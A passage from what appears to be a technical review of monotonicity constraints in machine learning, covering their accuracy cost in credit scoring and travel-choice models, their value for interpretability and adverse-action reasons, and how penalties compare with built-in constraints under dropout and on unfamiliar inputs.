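Koklev describes the 12.9% rise in the Brier score as mainly a loss of calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual default rates. But the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends only on how the model ranks the firms, fell by 14% to 16%, so the constrained models were also much worse at picking out the riskiest firms. The ordinary AUC can change little despite such a loss when few firms fail, and here only 4.7% did. The estimates are imprecise because the test data contain only about 150 bankruptcies. For XGBoost, the interval for the rise in the Brier score runs from 5.8% to 20.2%.

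### Reversing the signs on purpose

For the last column of the table, Koklev set every constraint in the wrong direction. For XGBoost, the average drop in AUC grew from 0.9% to 8.6%, and the average worsening in Brier score grew from 3.0% to 11.0%. The effect was largest on Give Me Some Credit, where the drop in AUC grew from 0.2% to 21.2%.

A model with a reversed constraint on missed payments can satisfy it by ignoring that feature, rather than by predicting that missed payments make a borrower safer. Much of the accuracy lost with reversed signs is therefore what the constrained features would have contributed. This explains why the loss is so large when six of only ten features are constrained.

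The loss in accuracy tends to rise with the size of the data set, from 2.5% at 700 cases to 21.2% at 105,000, but is 9.7% for the largest. The theory implies a rise, but the data sets differ in so many other ways that the pattern is only weak support for it.

Koklev takes the large gap between the accuracy loss with the original signs and the loss with the reversed signs as confirmation that the original signs were right. The gap confirms them only as a group, because reversing 41 signs at once cannot show whether three of them were wrong from the start. On the Polish data, the reversed signs reduced accuracy only 1.6 times as much as the intended ones, compared with about seven times on the Taiwanese data and about 100 times on Give Me Some Credit. One would expect such a small ratio if many of the original signs were doubtful. Reversing or dropping one constraint at a time would be a better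 check.

### Constrained choice models built by boosting

Boosting has also produced constrained models of travel choice. *ParamBoost* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026) models each option's utility as a sum of piecewise cubic curves, one per input. Salvadé and Hillel added constraints in steps to a model of London trips and measured cross-entropy (the negative log-likelihood averaged over trips, so lower is better) on test data.

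| Model of London trips | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.731 |
| Boosted curves, no constraints | 0.6734 |
| Smooth curves | 0.6749 |
| Also: each input affects only its own option | 0.6744 |
| Also: required signs | 0.6792 |
| Also: required curvature | 0.6757 |

Constraining the signs of the effects of costs, travel times, transfers and congestion worsened the cross-entropy by 0.0048 from the previous step, which is small compared with the gain of nearly 0.06 from replacing logistic regression with boosted curves. Most of the learned curves hardly changed, but the constraint corrected an effect of cycling time that conflicted with behavioural theory. Zhou and colleagues also found a wrong average sign for cycling time in their London data, where very few people cycled.

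Adding a curvature constraint recovered most of the loss. For most inputs, it requires each extra minute or pound to matter less as the total grows. This restriction can't improve the best fit available, so the recovery must come from lower variance or easier training. It may also partly reflect a choice made after looking at the data, because Salvadé and Hillel began with the same curvature for every input and reversed it for bus and rail times after finding that it didn't fit. The results come from a single split of the data, and differences of a few thousandths could change with a different split.

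Salvadé and Hillel's second paper, *A unified interpretable choice modelling framework with non-linear utility functions* (2026), builds nine types of choice model by boosting and tries four kinds of curve in each. In eight of the nine types, higher times and costs must lower utility. The boosted models beat their linear counterparts in 35 of 36 comparisons. For the basic logit, the test cross-entropy fell from 0.812 to about 0.792. The paper includes no unconstrained boosted models for comparison, so it doesn't measure how the constraints affect accuracy. The results do show that curves improve on straight lines and that much of this gain remains under sign constraints.

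The same experiments compared smooth curves with curves that can jump. In the basic logit, the gap between training and test cross-entropy was 0.040 for the smoothest curves and 0.066 for those with jumps. Salvadé and Hillel conclude that smoother curves overfit less. But test cross-entropy was almost identical, at 0.792 and 0.791 respectively, so the gap was smaller because the smooth model fitted the training data less well. Smoothness did improve test cross-entropy in the one model type without sign constraints, from 0.854 to 0.843. Sign constraints may already have removed much of the overfitting in the other types.

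### A price in extra dimensions

Krasnov and colleagues measure how many extra outputs a network needs to be monotone, instead of how much accuracy it loses. Their theorem concerns feature extractors, which turn an input such as an image into a short list of numbers called an embedding. In a good embedding, similar inputs are close together. Suppose an extractor outputs N numbers, k of which are not monotone in the inputs, and places each group in a data set inside a separate ball. The theorem guarantees that a monotone extractor can separate the same groups with N + k numbers, at most twice as many.

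The idea is to split each non-monotone function into an increasing part and a decreasing part. For example, demand that peaks at noon might follow x − x², where x runs from 0 to 1 over the day. A monotone extractor can't output this curve, but it can output x and x² separately, and a later step can subtract x² from x.

One extra number is always enough to make an extractor monotone without losing information. The construction adds a steep line, as Nolte and colleagues do. Let S be the sum of the inputs. The new extractor outputs F + λS for each original function F, along with λS itself. It is monotone if λ is large enough, and subtracting λS from the other outputs recovers the originals. In practice, though, a large λ makes all the numbers depend mostly on S, so the groups become long and thin and are hard to tell apart by distance.

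The step that reads the embedding has to be free to subtract, so the final prediction is not monotone, and the theorem does not mean that a monotone model can predict as well as any other. A lender who needs a monotone risk score could not use the embedding this way. The theorem also proves only that a suitable extractor exists, not that training will find it.

To test the theorem, Krasnov and colleagues trained monotone and unconstrained Kolmogorov–Arnold networks on four public data sets to compress each example into an embedding of 2 to 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. They then classified each example by its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding. On handwritten digits and dry beans, the monotone network was less accurate than the unconstrained one when their embeddings were the same size, but more accurate when its embedding was twice as large. On telescope data, the monotone network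 was more accurate even at the same size.

Another test used images of a bright spot generated from three factors: width, height and brightness. Increasing any of them makes pixels brighter. The monotone network reconstructed the images less accurately than an unconstrained network, with an error of 12.1 against 5.8, but its embedding followed the true factors much more closely, with a rank correlation of 83% against 49%. This correlation compares the sum of the three learned numbers with the sum of the three factors, which favours the monotone network. An unconstrained network might represent a factor perfectly but with the sign reversed, which would lower its score.

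### Which baseline is fair

In the same paper, the unconstrained baseline was extremely weak on the random polynomials with six inputs, with a median squared error of 16,063 compared with 0.05 for the monotone network. Krasnov and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting without a monotonicity constraint. But the true outputs lie between 0 and 1, so predicting 0.5 everywhere would give an error of at most 0.25. Almost any ordinary safeguard against extreme outputs would have closed most of the gap, so its size doesn't measure what monotonicity adds.

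An unconstrained model is a fair baseline if it differs from the constrained model only in lacking the sign constraint and is tuned equally well. Koklev's design comes closest to this, because both versions go through the same search over settings that limit overfitting. However, each result comes from a single split into training and test data, so the reported intervals reflect variation in the test cases but not in the training sample.

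Feng and colleagues switched off weight decay, a standard method that discourages large weights, to isolate the effect of their penalties. This shows what a gradient penalty adds to an otherwise unregularised network, but not whether weight decay alone would have given the same likelihood on the 1,000 Chicago trips. The penalised networks also had an extra setting to tune, the penalty weight, with about seven values to choose from. The gain in regularity is too large for these doubts to matter much, but they do matter for the gain in likelihood.

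The right baseline also depends on the decision. A lender who has to satisfy a sign rule needs comparisons between monotone models, because it can't legally use any other kind. A planner who is free to choose should also consider the plain logit. In the 1,000-trip samples, the logit predicted the chosen mode more often than any of the networks (71.8% of the time in Chicago and 74.6% in London). The best penalised networks had a higher likelihood than the logit in both cities, so they are the better choice for forecasting market shares, where the probabilities matter more than the most likely option.

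## What the constraints do for interpretability

A monotonicity constraint lets people know which way a model's output can move when an input changes. If a lender's network is constrained to be non-decreasing in missed payments, one more missed payment never lowers an applicant's predicted risk, as long as the other inputs stay the same. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2019) argue in *MonoNet* that people find linear classifiers easy to understand because they can see at once whether the output rises or falls with an input.

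The constraints guarantee only the direction of each input's effect. For example, two risk scores could be 0.01m + 3u and m × u, where m is the number of missed payments and u is the share of the credit limit in use. Neither score falls when m or u rises, so a reader who knows only the signs can't tell them apart. But missed payments hardly matter in the first score, while in the second they matter a lot for someone who uses the whole limit and not at all for someone who uses none of it.

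Sign constraints also don't determine how the model ranks most pairs of applicants. They guarantee an order only when one applicant is at least as bad as the other on every constrained input and equal on the rest. With six independent, continuous inputs, all constrained, the chance that one of two random applicants is worse on all six is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Real credit inputs tend to worsen together, which raises this chance, but unconstrained inputs lower it because they have to match exactly.

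Nor does a guaranteed sign give a reason, because the modeller chose it before training.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders in the United States that refuse credit must give the specific, principal reasons under section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Telling applicants that their score was too low isn't enough. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. But the lender must disclose a factor such as the age of a car if it was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

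Neither section 1002.9 nor its official interpretation requires monotonicity, although *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) states that regulation prescribes monotone relationships in credit scoring.

Recent changes do not appear to add such a requirement. In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which dealt with refusals based on complex algorithms. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that a new circular in May 2026 restated the duty to give specific and accurate reasons, however complex the model. The 2026 amendments to Regulation B affect disparate impact, special purpose credit programmes and small-business lending deadlines, according to Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026).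 Colorado will go further than the federal rules from January 2027. Banks there will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers the data behind a refusal and let them correct errors, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026).

The argument for monotonicity is that without it, an accurate reason for a decision can be bad advice. Suppose x in the example network, f(x) = relu(x) − 3 relu(x − 1) + 3 relu(x − 1.5), measures debt, the output measures risk, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.4. An applicant with x = 2.2 has a risk of 0.7. A typical successful applicant has x = 1.5 and a risk of 0. Debt accounts for the whole difference, so "amount of debt" is an accurate reason for the refusal. But if the applicant cuts the debt to 1, the risk rises to 1. In a monotone model, improving the named factor can't hurt, though it may not help,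 because the response can be flat.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, show how to divide the difference between a refused applicant D and a successful reference applicant A among the inputs. With two inputs, the contribution of the first is

½ [f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + ½ [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)].

Only the first input changes within each bracket. The second stays at the refused applicant's value in one bracket and at the reference value in the other. If f rises with the first input and D₁ is at least A₁, neither bracket can be negative. So if the applicant is worse than the reference on a constrained input, that input never counts in the applicant's favour. With more than two inputs, the method averages over every order in which they could change.

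Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo tried this on simulated credit card data with ten inputs, six of them constrained. One applicant had a predicted default probability of 86%, against 1.6% for the reference applicant. Late accounts and overdue amounts accounted for 76% of the difference in log-odds, and the length of the credit history accounted for 30%. The total exceeds 100% because other inputs counted slightly in the applicant's favour. One of these was total debt, which was unconstrained. The applicant had much more debt than the reference applicant, so a lender would struggle to explain to a customer why it counted in their favour.

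The method has to evaluate invented applicants who combine the two people's inputs, and some of these are impossible. For example, one has two accounts that were late in the last six months but none in the last twelve. Nair and colleagues avoid such cases by changing closely related inputs together. Monotonicity fixes the signs of the contributions but not their order of importance, so the reasons still depend on the choice of reference. A comparison with the median applicant can emphasise different factors from a comparison with someone who barely passed.

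They also want the predicted risk to be continuous, because a model whose output jumps can give two nearly identical applicants very different risks. A monotone model's output can still jump, so continuity is a separate requirement.

### Additive models with monotone curves

One method that the CFPB accepts for choosing reasons is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average score on that factor among people who just passed. This is easiest if every factor has its own score, as in an additive model. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, use a small network for each input and add up the results:

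log-odds of default = β + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

A reader can plot each curve and see the size of an effect as well as its direction. There are no interactions to hide, at the price of excluding any that really exist. Chen and Ye penalise wrong slopes on a fine grid, which needs few points for a single input, and raise the penalty weights until no violations remain. (Their printed loop stops as soon as either of its two penalties reaches zero. It should continue until both do.)

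The second penalty enforces pairwise monotonicity, which compares the effects of two inputs. For example, a recent credit inquiry should raise the predicted risk at least as much as an old one. Let r be the number of recent inquiries and h the number of older ones. The rule is

f(r + c, h) ≥ f(r, h + c) whenever r = h and c > 0.

In an additive model, the curve for recent inquiries must therefore be at least as steep as the curve for older ones at every value. The condition r = h matters because extra inquiries may have a diminishing effect. Chen and Ye consider one recent inquiry clearly worse than one older inquiry, but they see no clear ranking between five recent inquiries and two recent plus three older ones.

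They tested the model on two public data sets. The table gives the AUC on the quarter of each that they held out.

| Model | Taiwan credit cards | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.6% | 77.9% |
| Ordinary network | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| Additive network | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| Additive network with monotonicity | 79.2% | 80.0% |

Neither the additive form nor the constraints reduced accuracy, so a lender with these data could use a model it can plot with no measurable loss. The 0.3-point gain on the Taiwan data comes from a single split and is too small to count as an improvement.

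The plots showed problems that the AUC did not. In Taiwan, the share of customers who defaulted rose with the delay in their latest payment up to three months, then fell at four. The unconstrained model's curve for that input turned down after two months, and two curves for earlier payments fell more sharply. With the constraint, the curve for the latest payment no longer fell, but it was almost flat beyond two months, which Chen and Ye call "undoubtedly incorrect in practice". The constraint had stopped the curve from falling but had not made it rise enough, and a reader who knew only that the model was monotone would not have noticed this error.

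On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, all three curves for late payments rose even without a constraint. But a payment 30 to 59 days late raised the predicted risk more than one 60 to 89 days late, so a customer a month behind could improve their score by waiting another month to pay. The pairwise constraint put the curves in the expected order.

The constraint does not remove every customer's incentive to delay a late payment further, because it compares the two curves only at equal counts. Suppose successive payments 60 to 89 days late add 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 to the score, while those 30 to 59 days late add 0.5, 0.25, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.03. The longer delay adds more at every count, as the constraint requires. But if a customer already has four of the longer delays and none of the shorter ones, a new late payment adds 0.5 if the customer pays within 59 days and only 0.05 if the customer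 waits until day 60. Preventing this requires a stronger rule: the smallest step on the curve for longer delays must be at least as large as the largest step on the curve for shorter ones.

### Monotone features inside a network

Pixels have no expected sign, since a brighter pixel doesn't always make an image look more like a 3. For such inputs, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez apply the constraint further inside the network. The first layers of their MonoNet are unrestricted and compute a few features. The remaining layers use positive weights, so the output is monotone in each feature. A trainable scale factor for each feature lets the output either increase or decrease with that feature.

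A MonoNet with three such features was more accurate than both a decision tree and a simple points system on three of five data sets. In one of these, the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and the MonoNet was 84.3% accurate, against 82.2% for the tree and 75.3% for the points system.

The features have no names, so someone has to work out what they mean. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez rank the training examples by each feature and compare the two ends of the ranking. On the income data, the ranking for the first feature had mostly women who had never married at the top and married men at the bottom. A higher value of this feature lowered the predicted chance of a high income. But marriage also separated the ends of the other two rankings. Because marriage changes all three features at once, knowing the direction of each feature's effect is not enough to find the effect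 of marriage.

In a second example, a network mistook a handwritten 5 for a 3. The paper traces the error to a hidden feature that raises the score for 3, then to an image filter that raises that feature, and then to the part of the image where the filter responded. The first two steps rely on monotonicity, because without it a strong feature might count for or against the 3 depending on the other features. The last step, from the filter back to the pixels, is not guaranteed to be monotonic. According to the paper, editing that part of the image would have unpredictable effects.

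The constraint doesn't have to exclude any function because, as Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez point out, the last layer of an ordinary network is already monotone in the features that feed into it. But since every ordinary network has features like this, monotonicity alone can't make features understandable. Having only three features to examine probably helps more.

Liu and colleagues tried something similar with pairs of digits. Convolutional layers fed into two units, A and B, and a further hidden layer turned these into the probabilities of the two digits. The probability of the first digit had to rise with A and fall with B, and the probability of the second had to do the opposite. The researchers then removed the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients for unit A. In the monotone network, this turned a 2 into something like a 7. In the network without the constraint, it made little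 visible difference to the digit.

A plausible explanation is that in the monotone network, A can only be evidence for the first digit, so a map of the pixels that activate A also shows where that evidence is. In an unconstrained network, A can count for either digit. The experiment is mainly an illustration, because it shows one image for each of three pairs of digits and the reader judges the results by eye.

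### When the required sign is wrong

A model with all the expected signs is easier to explain, and it is tempting to conclude that it is also closer to the truth. That doesn't follow when inputs are related to each other. Let a be how much financial trouble a borrower is in and b how much help the lender gives. Suppose the risk is

y = 2a − b,

so that trouble raises the risk and help lowers it. Lenders give more help to borrowers in more trouble, so b = a + noise. Let a have a variance of 1 and the noise, which is independent of a, a variance of 0.5.

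When only b and y are considered, borrowers who get more help are riskier. The covariance of b and y is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the variance of b is 1.5, so the slope is 0.5/1.5 ≈ +0.33. Among borrowers in equal trouble, the slope is −1. Both figures are correct, but +0.33 is a marginal slope, which lets a vary along with b, while −1 is conditional on a, as an input gradient is.

Suppose an expert who knows the first figure requires a non-negative coefficient for b. The best linear model then sets that coefficient to 0, and the coefficient of a falls from 2 to 1:

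| Model | Coefficient of a | Coefficient of b | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| b not negative | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The constrained model looks right but is wrong about both inputs. It assigns no effect to help and halves the effect of trouble. The coefficient of 1 is correct as the net effect of trouble when help follows in the usual way. But nothing in the model indicates this, and a reader who takes the coefficient as the effect of trouble with help held fixed will underestimate that effect by half.

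The Taiwanese card data may contain a real case of this kind. Chen and Ye suggest two reasons why customers four months behind defaulted less often than those three months behind. Collection agencies may have pressed them harder to pay, and people with the worst records may not have been able to get a card. The data contain no information on either. If collection agencies explain the lower default rate, the pattern is real for customers whom agencies pursue. A lender who will keep using those agencies should then want the model to learn it, but a lender who wants to know how risky such customers would be without the agencies should not.

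### Seeing the unexpected sign first

The opposing view is that a modeller should investigate an unexpected sign before suppressing it, as Kennedy advises for regressions. A hard constraint prevents this investigation because it keeps the unexpected sign from appearing in the fitted model.

In 2018, Tan and colleagues trained an unconstrained network on data that the credit-scoring company FICO had released for a public competition. FICO had encouraged entrants to make their models monotone in 16 of the inputs. Tan and colleagues then fitted an additive model to the network's predictions, which gave them one curve per input. For 15 of the 16 inputs, the curve had the expected direction. The exception was the number of months since the borrower last opened a credit account. Experts expected risk to fall as this time grew, but the network's predicted risk rose.

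The curve only approximated the network, so they also checked the network itself. They varied the input across its range for each borrower, holding the other inputs fixed, and the predicted risk rose for 70% of them.

They did not establish why. The experts may have been wrong, but another input could also explain the result. The data included the number of accounts opened in the last 12 months, which had the expected effect. Once a model includes that input, the time since the latest account carries different information. A long gap might, for example, be a sign that other lenders have been turning the borrower down. Experts who think about one input at a time tend to know the sign of its marginal effect, but the constraint applies to its effect with the other inputs held fixed. A network constrained from the start would probably have shown a flat or slightly falling curve, and the discrepancy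 would have gone unnoticed.

Chance also produces wrong signs, especially when inputs are closely related, so an unexpected sign is not enough reason for lenders to deploy the model. A sensible procedure is to train without the constraint, investigate any surprises, and then decide which signs to impose.

### The penalty weight as a diagnostic

Supporters of soft constraints can reply that a penalty need not hide a conflict between the data and the constraint, because the weight needed to remove a wrong sign shows how strong the conflict is. The final weight in Liu and colleagues' certification loop is one such measure. If a network passes at a weight of 1, the conflict was slight, whereas a network that needs 10,000 probably had to overcome a strong one.

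In the example of trouble and help, the exact weight is easy to find. Let q be the coefficient of b, and add the plain penalty λ max(0, −q) to the mean squared error. At the constrained solution, the remaining error is minus the noise in b, and lowering q slightly reduces the squared error at a rate of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The penalty must grow at least that fast to stop q from becoming negative, so the smallest sufficient weight is λ = 1. In general, for a linear model with one constrained input, it is

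2 × (size of the wrong coefficient) × (variance of the input that the other inputs don't explain).

The second factor limits what the diagnostic can detect. If the noise in b had a variance of 0.005 instead of 0.5, a weight of 0.01 would be enough to remove the negative coefficient, even though the true effect of help would still be −1. A low weight can therefore mean either that the belief is right or that the data provide only a weak test of it. The weight also depends on the units of the input and, in a network, on the penalty points and the training procedure.

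With a single weight for all inputs, as in Liu and colleagues' loop, the modeller can't tell which constraint conflicts with the data. Separate weights would help, as would dropping one constraint at a time and measuring the change in error on new data. In the example, dropping the constraint on b cuts the mean squared error from 0.5 to 0. Neither method explains the conflict, so someone still has to find out whether confounding, bad data or a mistaken belief caused it.

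### Corrections that should not make things worse

*When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studies a different use of monotonicity, in models that first predict concepts people understand and then use them to predict a label. For example, a model might describe the shape and margin of a lump in an ultrasound image before estimating whether it is malignant. A radiologist can correct a wrong description, but this sometimes makes the model's diagnosis worse, particularly if the radiologist corrects only some of the errors.

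A monotonic penalty, proposed earlier by other researchers, discourages this by penalising any rise in the prediction loss from one correction to the next. Like sign constraints, it is meant to make a model respond to changes as people expect. However, it constrains the loss over a sequence of corrections rather than the sign of an input gradient, so the results are only indirect evidence about sign constraints.

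Lai and colleagues tested the penalty on photographs of 200 bird species, using 80 sets of 50 concepts. They measured harm as the largest rise in average loss above its starting value during partial corrections, and it fell in all 80 sets. Accuracy before any correction barely changed, but the negative log-likelihood got worse in all 80 sets, both before and after corrections. The average increase was about 0.005 after adjusting the models' confidence, and nearly all of it was present before any corrections. Because harm is measured from the starting prediction, a worse starting prediction makes corrections look less harmful.

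To remove this effect, Lai and colleagues fixed the starting predictions and trained only the response to corrections. The penalty then cut the average harm from single corrections to 8.5% of its previous level, but it also cut the average benefit to 9.3%, so the model had mostly learned to respond less. When they rescaled the models' responses to cause equal harm on the data used for fitting, the penalised and unpenalised models had practically the same average harm, benefit and likelihood on new images.

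Penalty weights of 1 and 3 did not worsen the likelihood after partial corrections, but they achieved only 10% and 28% of the reduction in harm achieved at the original weight of 100. Weights of 10 and above worsened the likelihood. When both approaches had the same maximum harm, the full penalty raised the average loss above its starting value at some point less often than simple rescaling did, in 45% of the tested correction orders compared with 61%. However, the rescaled model had the better likelihood before, during and after the corrections.

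## Whether the expected behaviour holds outside the training data

A model can be reliable in three senses. The sign of its response to an input variable may stay correct on data unlike the training data. The sign may also stay correct when the model changes, for example through retraining or the random removal of units. The third sense is that the model's predictions may stay accurate.

At new inputs, a penalty helps only with the sign, and only near the points where training evaluates the penalty. For example, subtracting 2 relu(x − 3.5) from the monotone example g(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5) + relu(x − 2) changes nothing up to x = 3.5, so it affects neither the data loss nor a penalty computed on [0, 3]. Beyond 3.5 the slope is 1 − 2 = −1, and the output falls forever because there are no further creases. Evaluating the penalty at points up to x = 10 would detect this fall, but not one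 that started at 11.

Changing the network can reverse the sign of a slope even at inputs like those in the training data. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Some modellers also leave it on when they make predictions, run the network many times and use the spread of the outputs to measure uncertainty. Each run of this method, called Monte Carlo dropout, uses a slightly different network. For example, the function h(x) = relu(x) + 3 relu(x − 1) − 3 relu(x − 1.5) is monotone, with slopes of 1, 4 and 1 for positive x. Without its second unit, it falls with a slope of −2 from x = 1.5 onwards. A zero monotonicity penalty or a certificate for h therefore doesn't guarantee that this smaller network is monotone.

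With non-negative weights, each unit adds a non-negative term to the slope, so the slope stays non-negative whichever units dropout removes. Retraining can't break the constraint either.

### Risk histories with known answers

In real data, nobody knows the true response, so it is hard to tell whether an unexpected sign in a network's response is an error. In *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (October 2026), Tan avoids this problem by generating artificial borrowers. Each has a history of 24 exposures, such as the use of a credit limit over time. Exposures sometimes enter a long period of stress and occasionally spike. A formula then sets the risk of default, and in every formula used, a higher exposure either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged.

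Tan's own model summarises each history in two running numbers:

eₜ = α · eₜ₋₁ + g₁(xₜ) and mₜ = max(mₜ₋₁, g₂(xₜ)).

The first is a total in which old exposures fade at a rate set by α. The second is the highest exposure so far. Both g₁ and g₂ are non-decreasing, and so is the function that turns the two final numbers into a score. Raising any exposure therefore can't lower the score.

Tan compared this model with three other monotone models, three unconstrained models and two trained with a penalty. For the penalty, Tan made five copies of each training history with about a fifth of the exposures raised, and penalised any copy that scored lower than the original, with a weight of 1. Tan then tested each model on 128,724 pairs of histories in which one was at least as high as the other at every step. Some pairs differed at random, some differed in a single exposure or a block of exposures,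 and some came from a search for the worst case.

| Models | Wrong order, all pairs | Random pairs, risk depends on the peak | Random pairs, risk depends on the peak above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone by construction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalised | 34.5% to 35.6% | 6.3% to 6.7% | 28.4% to 28.8% |
| Unconstrained | 38.5% to 40.4% | 8.6% to 13.7% | 31.9% to 40.5% |

These two mechanisms are a hard test for the penalty, which looks almost useless on them. Tan chose them because unconstrained networks violate monotonicity most often on them. In both, only the highest exposure affects the risk, so raising a lower one usually makes no difference. Where the true slope is zero, even a tiny fitting error can give the wrong sign, and a tiny drop in the score counts as much as a large one. In another of Tan's experiments, an unconstrained LSTM, a standard network for sequences, had 6 violations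 when the risk depended on a fading total to which every exposure contributed, and 1,182 when the risk also depended on the peak.

The penalty was also weak. It squared each drop in the score and had a margin of only one millionth, so small violations were likely to remain. Tan acknowledges that heavier weights would reduce the violation rate but also lower accuracy. The 35% figure therefore describes one weight and one form of penalty on two difficult mechanisms. A better penalty could lead to far fewer violations, but it still wouldn't guarantee the right order away from the training data, because training applies it only to sampled pairs.

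Tan tested new inputs by multiplying every exposure in the test data by factors from 1.5 to 8. The monotone models still had no violations, while the LSTM averaged about 4,800 per factor, four times as many as on the original histories. The test shows that wrong signs become more common away from the training data. It did not include penalised networks, so it does not show how well a penalty would have limited them.

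Accuracy also fell, even without wrong signs. When exposures were multiplied by eight, the AUC fell from 0.854 to 0.815 for Tan's model and from 0.853 to 0.800 for the LSTM. A simpler monotone model, which used only the sum, mean, maximum, minimum and last value of each history, stayed at 0.843 throughout. Multiplying every history by the same factor doesn't change how borrowers rank on any of these five features.

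### Monotone models on both sides

Tan argues that a lender committed to monotone scores should compare a monotone network with the systems lenders already use, rather than with an unconstrained model, as studies usually do. Lenders already summarise histories with hand-picked features, such as the average over the last three months or the number of times an exposure passed a threshold, and feed them into boosted trees with sign constraints. If the features never fall when an exposure rises, the whole system is monotone. Since the lender already has this guarantee, the comparison tests whether a network that learns its own summary predicts better.

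On five mechanisms close to the design of Tan's model, the learned summary predicted only slightly better than constrained trees with hand-picked features, if at all, with AUC differences between −0.0003 and +0.0037. When the risk depended only on exposures early in the history, the learned summary reached an AUC of 0.689, far below the 0.760 of constrained trees that received all 24 exposures directly. The summary is a fading total, which always gives recent exposures more weight, so it can't represent a risk that depends only on old ones.

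Tan also compared constrained and unconstrained models on the same five mechanisms, and found that the constraint reduced accuracy by almost nothing. However, the true response was always monotone, and several of the mechanisms used the same fading total and peak as Tan's model. Default rates were about 25% in nearly all the experiments, far higher than in most loan books. The absence of violations is proved and so also holds on real data, but the accuracy results may not. Tan notes that artificial data can't show how often real borrowers follow such mechanisms.

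### A rule that survives dropout

The clearest test of dropout is in *Physics-Guided Architecture (PGA) of Neural Networks for Quantifying Uncertainty* (Daw, Thomas and colleagues, 2019), which predicts water temperature at different depths in lakes. Dense water sinks, so density should never fall with depth. Converting the predicted temperatures into densities with a known formula shows whether they obey this rule.

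Their network works down from the surface. At each depth d, it computes an increase in density, passes it through a relu so that it can't be negative, and adds it to the density Z of the layer above:

Z_d = Z_{d−1} + relu(…).

The ReLU keeps the increase non-negative, whichever units dropout removes before it. A small unconstrained network then predicts the temperature from the density and the other inputs.

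Daw and colleagues compared this network with an ordinary LSTM and with one whose training penalized density reversals. They made each prediction 100 times with a dropout probability of 20%. The table covers the individual runs for two lakes, with 40% of the training data.

| Model | Lake Mendota: wrong density order | Lake Mendota: error | Falling Creek: wrong density order | Falling Creek: error |
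|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 32% | 2.25 °C | 28% | 2.96 °C |
| LSTM with penalty | 34% | 2.30 °C | 27% | 2.84 °C |
| Built-in density rule | 1% | 2.09 °C | 0% | 2.19 °C |

The remaining 1% probably comes from the last step, which produces temperatures and is unconstrained. The network's density values always follow the rule, but the temperatures can imply slightly different densities.

Averaging the 100 runs reduced the share of reversals to between 7% and 12% in the two LSTMs. It also removed the difference in accuracy at Lake Mendota, where all three models had an error of about 1.6 °C. At Falling Creek, the network with the built-in rule was still more accurate, with an error of 1.88 °C against 2.12 °C for the penalised network.

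Daw and colleagues argue that dropout can undo what a network has learned from the penalty. Their results fit this explanation, but every run used dropout, so the results would look much the same if the penalty had never worked. Tan tested 200 dropout versions of the monotone model on 1,000 pairs of histories each and found no violations, which further supports building the rule in.

Monotone networks do not necessarily give a good measure of uncertainty. In Tan's tests, the spread of the dropout predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.2 with the actual errors. The correlation was about 0.76 for the spread across five separately trained monotone networks, but these took five times as long to train.

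### Inputs chosen by an optimiser

An optimisation algorithm that uses a learned model can give that model inputs far from its training data. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues, 2026) studied an algorithm that looks for the best point within a set of limits when the functions that define those limits are known only from samples. One application was minimising the transmission power of a mobile network while giving each user enough capacity.

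The algorithm repeatedly takes a point x, often outside the permitted region, and needs to know how far to shrink it towards zero. For an increasing function g with an upper limit y, the answer is

ρ(x, y) = the smallest r for which g(x / r) ≤ y.

If r is 2, for example, the algorithm has to halve every entry of x. The correct ρ never falls when an entry of x rises, never rises when the limit y is relaxed, and doubles when x doubles. Rashwan and colleagues trained networks to predict ρ, building in monotonicity, proportional scaling, both or neither.

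On inputs like those in training, even the networks without a monotonicity constraint were almost perfectly monotone, with a violation measure of at most 0.0001. The true ρ is monotone, and the networks learned this from the data. Tan's unconstrained networks were far less monotone, probably because many of the exposures had no effect on the risk, so small errors could easily reverse the sign.

The constraint still affected the results inside the optimiser. With 512 training samples, networks with proportional scaling built in found better solutions on all four families of test problems if they were also monotone. The monotone networks led by 6 to 14 percentage points of the objective reached with the true functions. With 8,192 samples, they led by 9 points on one family and by about 1 point on two others, and trailed by 4 points on the last.

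Rashwan and colleagues explain that the optimiser queries points unlike the training samples, where only the built-in constraint guarantees monotonicity. This is plausible, especially since the gain was usually larger with less data. But the near-perfect monotonicity was measured at inputs like those in training, in networks trained on a continuous supply of fresh samples, so we can't tell from it how often the networks in the main experiment had wrong signs at the points the optimiser visited. In the mobile network application, adding monotonicity to proportional scaling made almost no difference, with solutions at 75.4% and 74.9% of the reference objective.

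Ordinary test error was a poor guide to performance in the optimiser. For limits defined by random monotone networks, the version with neither property built in had a lower prediction error than the version with both (0.021 against 0.034), but its solutions were nine points worse in the main experiment with 8,192 samples.

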